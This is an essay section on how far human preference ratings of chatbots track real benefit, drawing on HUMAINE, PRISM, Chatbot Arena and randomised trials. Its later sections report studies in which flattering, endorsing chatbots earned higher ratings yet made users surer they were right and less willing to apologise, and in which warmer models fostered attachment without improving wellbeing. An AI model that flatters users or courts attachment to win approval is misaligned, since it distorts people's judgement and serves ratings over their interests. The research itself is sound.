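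HUMAINE may resemble this example. Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read the conversations, and it judged that users got what they wanted in 92.6% of them. An AI judge working from a transcript can miss a mistake that is stated confidently, so the true rate may be lower. But if both models usually succeeded, raters had to choose between them on other grounds. Standardised tests, by contrast, separate models by including questions that some of them get wrong.

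Raters' interest in style can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini came first on all five questions in Petrova and colleagues' results, including task performance and reasoning. (In their discussion, they instead put a DeepSeek model first on style.) Raters may have meant that Gemini handled ordinary tasks best, which is compatible with a lower position on harder tests. They may also have liked Gemini overall and so rated it higher on every question. The reverse happened when raters marked an irrelevant answer as less factual. The high tie rate on trust suggests that raters didn't simply repeat their overall choice on every question, but it doesn't rule out a smaller influence from that choice.

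PRISM and Chatbot Arena also ranked models differently, although both record human preferences. They had different participants, topics and answer formats, and PRISM instructed the models to keep their responses short. The rankings alone can't show which of these differences led to the disagreement.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that topics affect judgements. In conversations about controversial subjects, PRISM participants gave extra weight to length and penalised refusals less. About 61% of the conversations they analysed were about values or controversies, subjects that PRISM's researchers had asked for. A ranking could therefore change with the mix of topics even if the raters stayed the same. Researchers could have PRISM's participants judge responses to Chatbot Arena's questions, and Arena's visitors judge responses to PRISM's, to measure how much the ranking depends on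 the topics and how much on the raters' tastes.

The better ranking for someone choosing a model is the one whose users and tasks are closer to their own. A hospital that wants a model to summarise test results should give more weight to checked accuracy than to HUMAINE's conversations on sport and cooking, while a company building a recipe assistant might reasonably give more weight to those conversations.

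### Liking a model and benefiting from it

A 15-minute session can't show whether a rater will still like a model next month, or whether using it will do any good. Testing either requires giving people different models and following them over time.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, which they had made by adjusting the model's internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer ones joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user.

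After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. The first ratings therefore correctly indicated which versions would remain more engaging on average, but overstated by how much.

Preference judgements were a poor guide to benefit. After a month, the warm and cold groups had the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and similar social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small differences. Yet people in the warm group reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, and nearly six points more interest in seeking AI companionship in future.

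People liked moderately warm versions best and also became most attached to them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth. A developer who kept choosing the versions raters liked most would therefore tend towards the ones people became most attached to, with no sign that those people were better off.

People in the trial rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful on average (a difference of 0.22 points), and this hardly changed over the month. Health didn't differ between the versions either, so helpfulness ratings matched the health results better than engagement ratings did. The trial therefore doesn't show that every preference question is a bad guide.

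The same pattern appeared when Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or British politics. In the first session, people who discussed emotional subjects rated the chatbot as more likeable and engaging. Over the month, they found it less helpful, and they ended with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group (by 0.06 standard deviations). These results are a good reason to ask "which was more helpful?" as well as "which did you prefer?", although two comparisons in one trial don't prove that helpfulness predicts health.

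Each person in the trial rated a single version, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure what a blind comparison would. Someone who saw a warm reply next to a cold one might notice a greater contrast, or might find the warm one ridiculous. HUMAINE's researchers could test the lasting effects of a preference by asking some raters to use one of the two models they had compared for a month. At HUMAINE's pay rate, twenty ten-minute sessions would cost about £30 per person, over 13 times as much as HUMAINE's single session. That is too expensive for 23,000 people but affordable for a few hundred.

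### Flattery and judgement

A model can also win approval by telling people they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a version that endorsed what they had done, and others used one that didn't.

People rated the endorsing version's responses about 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. A later version of the work, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people and the same overall pattern.

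Whether this harmed anyone depends on who was right in the original conflict. In the live experiment, nobody heard the other side of the argument, and some people may have had nothing to apologise for. An earlier experiment with 804 people used invented conflicts based on cases in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Endorsement had a larger effect in that experiment, raising people's belief that the person was right by about two points. By the Reddit users' standard, the responses that people rated more highly also made their judgement worse. Both experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone went on to apologise.

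These results seem to conflict with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people chose the flattering response only about half the time. The flattery in that study was mostly in the wording, such as praise for the user's question, while Cheng and colleagues' chatbot approved of what the user had done. People may dislike obvious compliments but still welcome being told they behaved well.

The format could also explain the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters saw both versions side by side, where flattery is easy to notice, while Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one. If the format is the reason, blind comparison would have an advantage over asking people to rate a single chatbot. Researchers could test this by showing the same endorsing and non-endorsing replies together to some people and separately to others.

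Flattery is particularly hard to detect in a preference study, because a rater may choose a response for the same approval that makes it a bad one. Raters who miss a factual error can look it up afterwards, but to judge whether a chatbot was right to take their side in a quarrel, they may need to hear from the other person.

### Where preference is the right measure

Some qualities depend on the user's own reaction. If Ruth finds B's tone kinder than A's, a linguist can't show that she is mistaken. If she finds A's jargon hard to follow, A's answer has failed to communicate with her, even if a doctor would call it precise. A benchmark that checks only correctness would miss both the difference in tone and the confusing jargon.

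Ruth can also judge better than an expert whether advice fits her life. A sleep specialist might prefer A's nine tips because every one is sound, while Ruth prefers B's two because they suit her shifts. Her opinion should count for a lot here, but it is partly a prediction, and B's routine might not work for her.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that preferences reflect qualities people care about. Before their conversations, PRISM participants had said how much they valued seven qualities, such as creativity and safety. People who valued a quality more than others did gave higher scores, by an average of 0.93 points, to models that other participants had rated highly on it. When the researchers deliberately matched people's priorities with the wrong qualities, the link disappeared (−0.06). The effect is small, but a general liking for good models couldn't produce it.

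The link also disappeared when the researchers measured the qualities from the text alone, for example by counting cautious phrases as a sign of safety. People who valued safety didn't give higher scores to responses with more warnings. But counting warnings is a poor way to measure safety, and participants evidently didn't judge safety that way, so the result doesn't establish that they fail to act on their stated values.

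Even the preference for longer responses partly reflects what people want. Chen and colleagues searched participants' comments for requests about length. The search found requests for shorter responses from 7% of participants and for longer responses from 24%, though it missed many indirect requests. People who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. A short response was better for these people, and a ranking that ignored their choice would be a less accurate measure of what it was meant to capture.
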